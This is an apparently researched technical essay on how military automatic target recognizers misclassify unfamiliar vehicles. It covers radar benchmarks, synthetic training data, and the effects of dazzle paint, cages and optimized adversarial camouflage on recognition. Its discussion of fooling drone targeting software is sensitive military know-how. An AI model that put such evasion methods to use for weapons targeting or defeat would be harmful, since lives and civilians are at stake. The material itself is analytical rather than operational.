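Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, offer an account that fits the tanker better. When a low top logit succeeds in exposing an unknown object, they argue, this is mainly because familiar features are absent. The network has not detected anything new. The four-feature network illustrates what follows for different vehicles:

| Vehicle | Cab, wheels, turret, tracks | Logits (tank, truck, carrier) | Answer |
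|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0.5 | Truck, 0.95 |
| Milk tanker | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0.5 | Truck, 0.95 |
| Rocket launcher on a truck chassis | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0.5 | Truck, 0.95 |
| Truck with a small turret | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 1 | Truck, 0.67 |
| Army truck half hidden by a hedge | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0.25 | Truck, 0.76 |
| Hovercraft | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 for each class |

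The tanker's cylinder and the launcher's tubes do not affect the score, because the classifier never needed a feature for either to tell tanks, trucks and carriers apart. They would lower the score only if they hid familiar parts. The small turret does lower it, because turrets are evidence for another known class. A real army truck half hidden by a hedge scores lower than the milk tanker, so a threshold that rejects the tanker also rejects the truck.

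The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs scaled far beyond the training images, so it does not apply to the launcher. It is still a reason not to rely on the hovercraft's low score, because an object with no familiar parts may activate some features strongly by accident and receive a confident label.

In one of several tests of their hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and counted how many features exceeded a value of 1 in each image. Images of the known classes had about ten such features on average, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

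In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on eight classes, including boats and trains, and held out seven, including buses and cars. They first blurred the objects in images of known classes to learn which features responded to the object rather than the background. For the held-out objects, nearly all the variation in the top logit (the highest class score) came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise its score. In the image with the lowest top logit, weak responses from these features lowered it by 6.2. Features that count against a class, which are usually weak for a known object, lowered it by another 1.1, and everything else by about 0.2. Among the held-out objects with the highest top logits, some activated the score-raising features more strongly than an average member of the class they were mistaken for.

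Dietterich and Guyer's experiments also support the hedge example. When they compared blurred known objects with clear unknown ones, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing. They also expect the method to fail when a known and an unknown object share an image, because the known object supplies all the familiar features. A target recognizer partly avoids this problem by classifying small cut-outs, though vehicles parked close together may still appear in the same cut-out.

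A network may compute a feature for the launcher tubes but give it almost no weight. *COSTARR* (2025) points out that the class weights shrink many features so much that they hardly affect the top logit. In the invented network, this would be a fifth feature with weights near zero. A method that uses the features directly could still draw on that information, which is one reason researchers have proposed scores to replace softmax.

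If familiarity drives the answer, unknown objects should be harder to flag the more they resemble known ones. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in animals in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained networks on 745 bird species and tested them on others. For unseen species from the same genus as a known one, AUROC was only 0.68. A similar test on insects gave 0.75. AUROC generally rose with biological distance but fell again for plants and fungi. The researchers suggest that plants looked familiar because they were in the background of many training photos. A military recognizer could likewise treat an unknown object as familiar because it appears near a muddy track or treeline like those behind most of its training vehicles.

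Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier confusing similar classes with high confidence. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) also trace overconfidence to unknown classes whose features overlap with those of known ones in *Known Meets Unknown*, though they did not test vehicle images. The obvious military case is an unknown vehicle that shares a chassis with a known one.

### What larger pretrained models change

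If the problem is missing features, training on more classes should help, because the network then needs more features to tell them apart. Dietterich and Guyer compared a network trained on ten classes with one trained on the same ten plus 80 others, scoring both using only the ten original logits. With the extra classes, AUROC for detecting a further ten unseen classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886. The equivalent for a vehicle recognizer would be to train it on labeled buses, tankers and tractors, even if nobody needs those labels in use.

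*Pretraining* goes further by first training a large network on a huge, general image collection. Li and colleagues found that this generally improves detection of unknowns, but slowly when they resemble known classes. Their largest model was a version of DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on images from the internet. To find the best result its features could support, they trained a simple classifier on both known and unknown images, an advantage no fielded recognizer has. The classifier still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and the practical detection methods did worse.

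How much of the problem remains depends on the test. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of images from known classes, the models also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from outside those classes. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that DINOv2 features improved accuracy on known classes but did not stop confident acceptance of similar unknowns. Better features can even make wrong answers more confident, because they raise confidence in general.

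Pretrained models should therefore help most with the hovercraft and least with the launcher on a familiar chassis. Tests may also overstate how well these models handle unknown classes. Lang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch because general image collections may already contain the supposedly unknown classes. The internet photos used for pretraining probably include many milk tankers, and perhaps the enemy's latest vehicle on parade. Pretraining data is much less likely to include radar or thermal images of either, because such images are far rarer online.

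### Vehicles learned as background

All of this applies only if the detector passes the vehicle to the classifier. SAIP's detector looked for anything that stood out, but a learned detector is trained on examples of objects, so it may miss a new vehicle that an older detector would have picked up.

Detectors can learn to ignore new objects because of how people label the training images. Annotators draw boxes around the known classes and label nothing else. If a milk tanker stands behind a T-72, training treats the tanker as background and penalizes the detector for reporting it. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (2025) identifies the false assumption that unlabelled regions contain no objects as a reason detectors suppress new objects in use. According to *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026), known objects that annotators missed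 also make it harder to distinguish known from unknown objects and reduce detection performance.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced what happened to 15,704 objects of unknown classes in everyday photos. Their first detector, which had outputs only for its 20 known classes, placed a box on 67.3% of the unknown objects and gave each of these the name of a known class. Trucks, which were not among the 20 classes, were labeled "car" in 66% of cases. This count includes boxes that the detector might have ranked too low to report, so in use some of these objects would have received a wrong name and others would have gone unreported.

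The researchers then added a "not known" output and trained it on everything outside the known classes, including background. The detector put a box on most of the unknown objects and labelled them correctly, but reported only 0.52% of them, because it could report at most 100 boxes per image and patches of background filled those places. Background scored higher, with a median "not known" probability of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown object often looks somewhat like a known one, as a zebra looks like a horse, whereas a patch of sky looks like none of them. That resemblance would lower the object's "not known" score and so its place in the ranking. In a classifier, the same kind of resemblance leads to a confident wrong name for the tanker.

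Reversing the ranking raised the share of unknown objects found to 37.6%. Ranking boxes by how well they appeared to fit an object of any kind raised it to 43.5%, still less than half, and lowered accuracy on known classes by less than one point.

Detectors that report unknown objects also produce many false reports. *DualMem* (2026) examined the "unknown" reports of PROB, a strong detector of this type, and found that only 9.1% matched a labelled object of an unknown class. Another 23.9% matched known objects, and 46.3% matched no labelled object at all. Some of that last group may have been real objects that annotators had not boxed, so the share of useful reports could be higher. An analyst who checked every report would still spend much of the time looking at known vehicles and empty ground.

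## Vehicles and variants missing from the training data

Published tests on military vehicles mainly use radar images, especially those in MSTAR. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still use it. In the usual MSTAR test, the network must choose one of ten labels, so it labels every vehicle it fails to recognize as a different vehicle.

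### The MSTAR images and the standard test

The public MSTAR images show ten vehicle types from all sides. An airborne radar recorded them at a resolution of 0.3 metres, with the vehicles parked on grass. Most images have a depression angle of 15 or 17 degrees, and only some types also appear at steeper angles.

Researchers divide tests on these images into two groups. Under *standard operating conditions*, the training and test images have nearly the same sensor settings, targets and surroundings. The network trains on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees and classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

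In tests under *extended operating conditions*, the test images differ markedly from the training images, for example in the viewing angle or the equipment on the vehicle. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a 2021 survey, lists the most widely used versions of these tests. The common test of steeper angles has only three vehicle types, and the common test of new variants trains on four. A random guess is therefore right a third or a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth in the standard ten-class test. This makes a score of 90% on an extended test a weaker result than it looks next to a ten-class score.

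### Why 99% says little about new vehicles

*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) points out that the standard test uses the same individual vehicles as the training set, with the same equipment and parked in the same places. For nearly every test image, the training set has an image of the same vehicle viewed from the same direction but two degrees more steeply. A network could therefore do well by finding the closest match among images it has already seen.

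Because the vehicles stayed in place, the grass around them is also the same in both sets. Shaya measured how much this helps classification by setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image to zero in both training and testing, which removes the vehicle and leaves a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. A network still identified the removed vehicle correctly in 73.3% of the images.

That result shows that the grass contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but a network given the whole image might not use it. Another network, given only the vehicle, scored 98.5% without the grass. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya summarizes, gives better evidence of whether networks use the background. They took a classifier already trained on whole images and removed the background only at test time. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, nearly as far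 as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). Some of that drop may have come from the blanked-out pixels, which were new to the classifier, but the result still suggests that networks trained in the usual way depend heavily on the background.

Pretraining on radar images does not fix this. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 99.1% on whole images, the same as the network pretrained on ordinary photos, but 79.2% on grass alone, which was six points higher. A tester who compared only the whole-image scores would have missed this difference.

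### Unseen variants of the T-72 and BMP-2

Variants are hard for radar recognizers because small physical changes can have large effects on the image. El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016) explain in *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* that metal surfaces reflect radar pulses much as a mirror reflects light, so a slightly turned plate may send its echo elsewhere. They add that one part can shadow another, and that echoes from neighbouring points add up or cancel out depending on their exact positions. Kreucher notes in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* that pixel values in a radar image typically span four or five powers of ten. A few very bright points can therefore dominate what a network learns, unless engineers first compress the range.

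Camus and colleagues measured the effect on a neural network. They trained it on all ten MSTAR classes but included only one of the three T-72s and one of the three BMP-2s, then tested it on each variant separately. They repeated the training 100 times and averaged the results. The table lists each T-72 by serial number, with the share of its images that the network classified as "T-72".

| T-72 used in training | Tested on 132 | Tested on 812 | Tested on S7 |
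|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 93% | 65% | 65% |
| 812 | 72% | 96% | 72% |
| S7 | 71% | 84% | 91% |

Accuracy averaged 93.4% on the T-72 used in training and 71.6% on the other two. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.7%. SAIP, the template matcher of the 1990s, had also failed on some images of an unfamiliar T-72, but it labeled them "unknown" and never assigned a wrong class. This network had no "unknown" label, so it misidentified about 28% of the images of unfamiliar T-72s as other vehicles.

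Results varied widely between pairs of vehicles, which the averages don't show. A network trained on tank S7 recognized tank 812 in 84% of images, while one trained on tank 132 recognized it in only 65%. A network trained on the BMP-2 with serial number C21 did slightly better on a different BMP-2 (82%) than on C21 itself (80%). Depending on the pair, a tester with only one spare variant might have concluded that variants are harmless or that they lower accuracy by 20 points or more.

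Some of the loss may be due to the backgrounds rather than the vehicles. If the other tanks stood on different patches of grass, the network lost its background clues along with the familiar vehicles, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The experiment also covers only two classes, a limit that Camus and colleagues stress.

Template matchers had the same problem with variants. Worrell, Parker and Bryant describe research from the MSTAR period in which images of some vehicle types varied so much that classification became difficult, and "mixture templates" improved the results. The equivalent for a neural network is to train it on several variants, as the standard MSTAR test does by including all three T-72s and all three BMP-2s. This helps only with variants that have been imaged.

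### Training on synthetic images

Armies can rarely collect radar images of an enemy's newest tank from all sides. But they may have photos of it, from which an engineer can build a three-dimensional computer model and calculate what a radar would record. If networks could learn from these calculated images, a vehicle could become a known class before anyone had collected a real radar image of it.

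The US Air Force Research Laboratory made the SAMPLE dataset (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) to test this idea. It pairs real radar images of ten military vehicles with synthetic images of the same vehicles. In the usual test, a network trains on 806 synthetic images and then classifies 539 real ones. *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) reports over 95% accuracy from averaging several networks, and 91% from the best training recipe without averaging.

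Camus and colleagues argue that SAMPLE makes the task unrealistically easy. Its makers modelled the same vehicles that were measured, and used notes and photos to reproduce their equipment. All the images show the vehicles from directions between 10 and 80 degrees, out of a full 360. The makers also shifted each real image until the vehicle lined up with its synthetic partner. A fielded system couldn't do that, because it would need to know which vehicle it was looking at to choose the partner.

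To test this criticism, Camus and colleagues undid the alignment of the real test images and added the MSTAR variants of the T-72 and BMP-2 that the computer models did not match. They then ran ten training recipes, nine of them with the techniques that Inkawhich and colleagues had used. The best accuracy dropped from 91% to 49%. When they also shifted the training images at random by up to five pixels, so that the networks could not rely on exact position, the best accuracy rose to 66%.

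The same test included both misalignment and mismatched variants, so the figures do not directly show how much each lowered accuracy, but they do allow a rough bound. With one recipe, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 47.0%, then rose to 66.1% with random shifts. The computer models still matched the real vehicles for about 75% of the test data, and the rest showed mismatched variants. If the networks got all the mismatched variants wrong, their accuracy on the original vehicles would have been 47 ÷ 75, or 63%, which is the highest it could have been. Misalignment alone must therefore have reduced accuracy on those vehicles by at least 27 points.

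The variants' effect on accuracy is much less certain. After the random shifts, the networks might have classified 88% of the original vehicles correctly and none of the variants, or 66% of each. The large effect of misalignment is perhaps more worrying for a tester, because a tank a few pixels off centre would not usually be considered a new kind of target.

For a harder test, Camus and colleagues then generated their own training images with MOCEM, a radar simulator that their employer, Scalian, develops for the French defence ministry. For each of the ten MSTAR classes, they took one computer model from the internet and did not try to match it to the real vehicle. The bulldozer's blade was in the wrong position, some turrets pointed the wrong way, and the ZIL-131 had no front winch. An army's knowledge of an enemy vehicle would probably be similarly imprecise. The training method that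 had scored 91% on SAMPLE scored 20% on real MSTAR images, where guessing would score 10%. Training had gone smoothly in every case, so the failure appeared only in the test on real images.

Two techniques recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Domain randomization* varies conditions the engineers cannot know in advance, here the radar's resolution, the brightness of the ground, the sensor noise and the vehicle's position. It also randomly deletes half of the vehicle's brightest points so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. *Adversarial training* slightly changes the pixels of each training image in the direction that most increases the network's error, which forces the network to learn less fragile patterns. With both techniques and an average of ten networks, accuracy on real images reached 75%, ranging from 96% for the 2S1, a self-propelled gun, to 48% for the BRDM-2 scout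 car.

These networks recognized the T-72 in 77% of images and the BMP-2 in 80%, compared with 72% and 68% for networks trained on real images of one variant and tested on others. The comparison is not quite fair, because the networks trained on real images used an older design with none of the new techniques, and randomization might help them just as much. Still, a network trained without real radar images of a vehicle can apparently recognize it about as well as one trained on real images of a slightly different variant.

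Finding a vehicle may be easier to learn from synthetic images than identifying it. Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, inserted synthetic vehicles into real radar backgrounds and trained two detectors on the resulting images. On real vehicles, the detectors reached average precisions of 89% and 91% under a loose rule for how closely the reported box had to fit the vehicle, and 49% and 83% under the usual stricter rule. Average precision combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. The training and test scenes both used MSTAR backgrounds, so the results do not cover new terrain.

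### Changing one condition at a time

MSTAR is too small and uniform to measure how much each kind of change matters. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR partly to measure this. Over nearly two years, they flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and produced about 97,000 images, each in two versions. The standard test splits the images at random. Five other tests each change a single condition between training and testing. The table shows the best result among ten networks for each test.

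| What changes | Training images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency, from 9.6 to 14.6 GHz | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarization (orientation of the radio waves) | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 18,636 | 29.0% |

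The harder tests also have fewer training images, but this can explain only part of the decline, because the polarization and depression tests have the same number and their results differ by more than 40 points. Changes in the transmitted radar signal affect the results far less than changes in the viewing angle or the vehicle's surroundings. Liu and colleagues write that they found no good method for handling new scenes and angles.

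Taking the best of ten networks also makes the results look better than they are, because different networks scored highest under different test conditions. A military user has to choose one network before knowing which condition will change. ConvNeXt, a general-purpose image network, came within half a point of the top score on the random split and scored highest on new depression angles, but it scored 16.5% in new scenes.

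Even the 96.4% is hard to interpret. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, as Shaya notes, and a random split puts some of them in training and others in testing. The background helps identify the vehicles in this test too. With the vehicle removed from each image, Shaya's network still identified 63.3% of them, 25 times the rate of random guessing.

All six ATRNet-STAR tests use the same vehicles as the training data, so the benchmark's low scores are for vehicles the network was trained to recognize. None of the tests includes a variant like the T-72 with unfamiliar fuel drums.

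### Which name a missing vehicle gets

When a recognizer has no correct label available, the wrong label is seldom random. When SAIP mistook a Humvee for a known vehicle, it usually labeled it an M113. Shaya trained a neural network on radar images of 30 ATRNet-STAR vehicles from two depression angles and the other ten from only one. Shaya then tested the network at the angle missing for those ten, and repeated the experiment with different groups of ten until every vehicle had been left out at that angle once.

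| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy if no vehicle has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing vehicles if the other 30 do | Images of missing vehicles that get one of the other 30 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71% | 69% | 26% |
| 30° | 41% | 29% | 69% |
| 45° | 22% | 9% | 90% |

At the largest gap, 91% of the network's answers for missing vehicles were wrong, and 98% of those wrong answers named one of the 30 vehicles with complete data. If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 39 names, the share would have been 77%. Shaya suggests that the network associates the look of steep-angle images with those 30 vehicles, because they were the only ones it saw at steep angles in training, and so gives their names to steep images of other vehicles.

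Better coverage of most vehicles therefore made recognition of the rest worse. Shaya kept the number of training images per vehicle the same, but accuracy on ten vehicles fell from 22% to 9% when half the images of the other 30 came from the new angle. Military collections are also uneven, because an army can image its own vehicles from every angle but has to take whatever images it can get of an enemy's. If the pattern holds for military vehicles, a recognizer trained on such a collection would tend to mistake enemy vehicles for friendly ones when it saw them from angles that were rare in the enemy images.

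Testers could easily overlook this if they tested only the 30 complete vehicles. The network identified those correctly in 69% of images even at the largest gap, which would suggest that it handles the new angle fairly well. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident identifications, but the results include only the names the network chose, not the scores it gave them. The network had also seen the ten vehicles from another angle, so they were not wholly unknown and it could have named them correctly.

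A radar operator always knows the depression angle of a new image, so Shaya proposes that the software compare it with the closest angle in the training images of each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This does not require a better network, but it works only for vehicles on the list, so it would not help with a milk tanker.

### Asking for classes by name

*Open-vocabulary* models seem to avoid the need for a fixed list of classes. The best-known early example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions from the internet. It has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to produce similar features when a caption fits an image. To classify a vehicle, the user types a list of names, and the model picks the one whose features are closest to those of the image. An analyst who learns that milk tankers use a certain road can add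 "milk tanker" to the list without retraining the model.

The model still has to choose from the list it is given, though. If the list contains only "T-72", "BMP-2" and "ZIL-131", the closest name for the tanker will probably be "ZIL-131", just as with an ordinary classifier. Users can add hundreds of civilian vehicles or a phrase such as "some other vehicle", but they have to think of the right names, and the model has to have learned how the things they name look to the sensor in use. The name of a vehicle that first appeared after training is of little use to the model. A description such as "eight-wheeled truck with launch tubes" might work better, if the model can connect those words to the right parts of the image.

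For radar, that connection appears to be weak. In early tests on MSTAR, Shaya used the image features of CLIP and of SARCLIP, a 2026 model trained on radar images with text, without adjusting either model to the task. Both did so much worse than networks trained on MSTAR that Shaya left them out of the main experiments and gave no figures for them. The comparison favoured the trained networks, which could also use the grass they had seen in training, and it did not cover visible-light images. A convincing test on visible-light images would need military vehicles whose photos were not online when the model was trained, so that the classes are unknown to it.

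## Camouflage, unfamiliar views and unfamiliar scenes

A recognizer can also fail on a vehicle that its training data covered well. In late May 2026, photos began to appear on social media of Russian army Ural and KAMAZ trucks with bold white patterns over their dark paint. Only the paint was new on these trucks, which any recognizer built for the war in Ukraine would need to identify.

### Striped trucks on the supply roads

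*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two paint patterns on Russian trucks, broad zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both cover nearly the whole truck, including the tyres. The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War. In 1917 the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised high-contrast patterns for ships that made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's range and course, though they did not hide it.

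A Russian blogger wrote that the new paint was meant to confuse the Hornet attack drone, because the drone relies on AI-assisted targeting in the last phase of its flight. The claim appears in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. Newdick thinks the paint is more likely meant to work earlier, while software is still searching for targets.

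The two phases differ because of camera resolution. Suppose a drone's camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide and has a 40-degree field of view. At a distance of one kilometre, each pixel covers 38 cm of the scene, so stripes 30 cm wide blur together and the truck becomes a greyish shape about 20 pixels long. At 200 metres, each pixel covers less than 8 cm and the stripes are sharp. A test at one distance would not show how the paint works at the other.

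Todd Humphreys's remark that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution" fits how a network uses features. RFE/RL names forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol of Russia's invasion as obvious cues for an image recognizer. If a network has learned to count green paint as evidence for "army truck", the stripes remove some of that evidence and may also activate features that count towards another class. The cab's outline and the wheel spacing are unchanged. How far the score falls depends on how much the network relies on each of these cues.

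The public reports document the paint and the reasoning behind it, but none compares how often drones found or hit striped and plain trucks. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not stop the regiment's strikes, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and a commander would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. One of the Russian bloggers also doubted that the paint would affect modern drones.

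Videos of burning striped trucks would not show whether stripes affect detection by software, because they leave out the trucks that drones flew past. Measuring the effect would require counting the striped and plain trucks that came into view and how many of each the software flagged. In the October article *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) still calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, and so would have an incentive to claim more.

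### Human operators and thermal cameras

Humphreys told RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise, and that people are still closely involved. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), a July note from his research group, states that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones. White stripes make a truck much easier for a person to notice, so Newdick sees value in the paint only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, either directly or through a drone's camera.

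The Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object before the drone attacks it. Software can follow a selected object without identifying its class. If the software matches each video frame with the previous one, sharp stripes might even make the truck easier to follow.

Thermal cameras are another reason for doubt. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organization Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if a drone mainly used thermal imaging. She may be slightly overstating this, because white and dark panels warm differently in sunshine and a thermal camera could pick up the stripes faintly. Nick Reynolds, a land-warfare researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, considers it an open question whether the paint reduces a truck's thermal signature, and says much depends on how a drone combines its sensors.

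As a hypothetical example, suppose the software for the ordinary camera recognizes 30% of striped army trucks, the software for the thermal camera recognizes 80%, and their errors are independent. A drone that requires both to agree would recognize 24% of the trucks, while one that accepts either answer would recognize 86%. If each program also mistakes 10% of civilian trucks for army trucks, the first drone would flag 1% of civilian trucks and the second 19%. Requiring agreement protects civilians better, but paint can then defeat the system by fooling only one sensor.

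### Retraining and repainting

Retraining can restore recognition because the new images get the same label as the old ones. If half the trucks labelled "KAMAZ" are green and half are striped, green paint becomes a less useful clue. Training then makes the model rely more on what both kinds of truck have in common, such as their shape.

Humphreys told RFE/RL that retraining would take thousands of images of trucks with dazzle paint, and that the Russians could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. RFE/RL suggested this might already be happening, because photos of swirls had followed photos of stripes. But Newdick had published photos of both by 1 June, only days after the first sightings, so the swirls were probably not a response to retraining.

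Newdick points out that Ukraine could also train drones to look for the patterns painted on the trucks, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag similar-looking things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. Such mistakes would be serious on a road that delivery vans also use.

Developers could instead train on so many different paint schemes that the network stops relying on paint. If this worked, a new pattern would no longer restart the cycle. Camus and colleagues did something similar for radar when they randomized conditions they could not know in advance. Nobody has shown publicly that the approach works for dazzle paint, and Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of new patterns.

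### Cages, logs and missing turrets

Armies also change how their vehicles look without trying to fool a recognizer. Newdick lists trucks with log armour, "cope cages" (metal screens against drones), nets, spikes and "turtle tanks" (tanks under a large improvised metal shell). Crews make these changes mainly to survive explosions.

The effect of these modifications on a recognizer should depend on the viewpoint. A cage over a tank's roof leaves the tracks visible from the side but covers much of what a drone sees from above. A turtle tank's shell can hide the turret from every direction. Dietterich and Guyer's account implies that hiding familiar features should lower the score for "tank", and a shell that resembles a shed or a truck body could raise the score for something else. Unlike paint, added metal also changes the radar image, as fuel drums did for one of the T-72s in the SAIP test.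 Newdick reports no recognition rates for these modifications.

Damage also changes how a vehicle looks. Project Maven is the US military's main program for recognizing objects in drone and satellite images. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told The Wire China in 2026 that its algorithms could not identify tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing strike damage. If software classifies a wreck as a working tank, commanders may strike it again.

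Some additions are more deliberate, such as the old tyres Russia began using to cover parked bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024, without giving figures, that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Newdick says the tyres are meant to counter missiles and drones that match sensor images against stored ones. SAIP's template matcher worked on the same principle, so this kind of change can affect older recognition methods as well as neural networks.

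### Experiments with branches, nets and camouflage clothing

According to Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The estimate does not distinguish between vehicles that were hidden from any camera and vehicles that were visible but that the software failed to recognize.

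Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch research organization TNO, studied the second problem in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026). They trained a detector on 360 photos of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photos of camouflaged vehicles from the internet. The test covered seven of the types, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks. Performance dropped substantially, even though most photos were close-ups from ground level in which the vehicle was still clearly visible. The main difficulty was therefore telling similar vehicles apart.

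The researchers then used image-generating software to add camouflage to the training photos. They measured the result by *mean average precision*, on a scale from 0 to 100. This is the mean, over all classes, of the average precision used in the radar experiments with synthetic vehicles.

| Camouflage in the test photos | Number of photos | Gain from adding generated camouflage to training |
|---|---|---|
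| Branches and other foliage | 93 | 20.1 points |
| Netting | 141 | 14.4 points |
| Multispectral covers | 69 | 4.4 points |

Multispectral covers reduce a vehicle's visibility to several kinds of sensor at once. Photos of them are rare in general image collections, so the image generator lacked examples, much as the recognizer did. Stein and colleagues got the 4.4-point gain only after adjusting the generator with 14 pairs of example images. Stripes should be easier to generate because there are many photos of zebras. If so, Ukraine might need far fewer real photos of dazzle-painted trucks than Humphreys suggested.

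Camouflage hides parts of a vehicle and changes how the rest looks. To separate these effects, the researchers trained another detector on photos with plain black bars across the vehicles. Training on these photos helped less than training on realistic camouflage. If hidden parts were the only problem, the bars should have helped about as much, so the texture of leaves and nets apparently matters too.

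The drop from plain to camouflaged vehicles is harder to interpret than these gains. The researchers had no photos of the same vehicle before and after its crew covered it, so the two sets of test photos also differ in scenery and lighting. This problem doesn't affect the gains, which were measured by comparing detectors on the same photos. But a drone's camera looks down from much farther away than the cameras that took these photos, and at that distance a net may hide a vehicle altogether.

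Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, compared software with human observers. In the first of three experiments, they digitally inserted a person in camouflage clothing at many positions in a photo of sandy scrubland and a photo of Amsterdam. They recorded how confidently YOLOv4-tiny, a small general-purpose detector, identified a person. They also measured how long volunteers took to find camouflaged people and how far to the side volunteers could look and still make them out.

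The detector's confidence generally matched human performance, with low scores for figures that people found hard to spot. The two differed at close range because the detector was especially sensitive to high-contrast parts of the clothing that broke up the shape of the body. This supports the idea behind dazzle paint more than any report from Ukraine does, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments used still images of people and a detector with no military training. Behaviour can also make a person unfamiliar to a detector. Lawfare describes a Pentagon test in which Marines somersaulted past one.

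### Patterns optimized against a network

The people who painted the trucks probably had no access to the software on Ukraine's drones. Their stripes are unfamiliar, but nobody chose them by measuring their effect on a particular network. To make an *optimized* pattern, a computer searches for an appearance that lowers a network's score for the correct answer. The search can find weaknesses that a person would never think of, and the result may not look like any ordinary paint scheme.

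Testers can estimate the effect of unfamiliar paint by photographing trucks in many paint schemes and averaging the results. That average is a poor guide to optimized patterns because their designers look for the worst case. However, a pattern optimized against one network may work less well against another, or against the same network after retraining.

Optimized patterns can also be conspicuous. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) tested patches designed to stop software from finding vehicles in images taken from above, and found that most of the patches were easier to detect than the vehicles themselves. Larger and more opaque patches confused the vehicle detector more, but software trained to look for patches also found them more easily, which made them less effective overall. Newdick sees the same weakness in the zebra stripes. This weakness may not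 last, because the patterns in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also looked stealthier to human judges than those from earlier methods.

### The Air Force missile test

A familiar target can also look unfamiliar from a new direction. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognizer. According to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but that its confidence implied 90% accuracy.

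If both figures are averages, an analyst who trusted the scores would expect 10 wrong answers in 100 and get about 75. The scores were so high that they would have given the analyst almost no reason to check the answers.

The public account leaves out most of what a tester would want to know, including the sensors used, the number of images and the definition of a correct answer. If the program had to choose among four types of missile, 25% would be no better than guessing. If it had to find missiles in a large landscape, 25% might mean that it missed three out of four missiles, or that three out of four of its reports were false. The 90% could be the average score for all answers or a typical score for the wrong ones.

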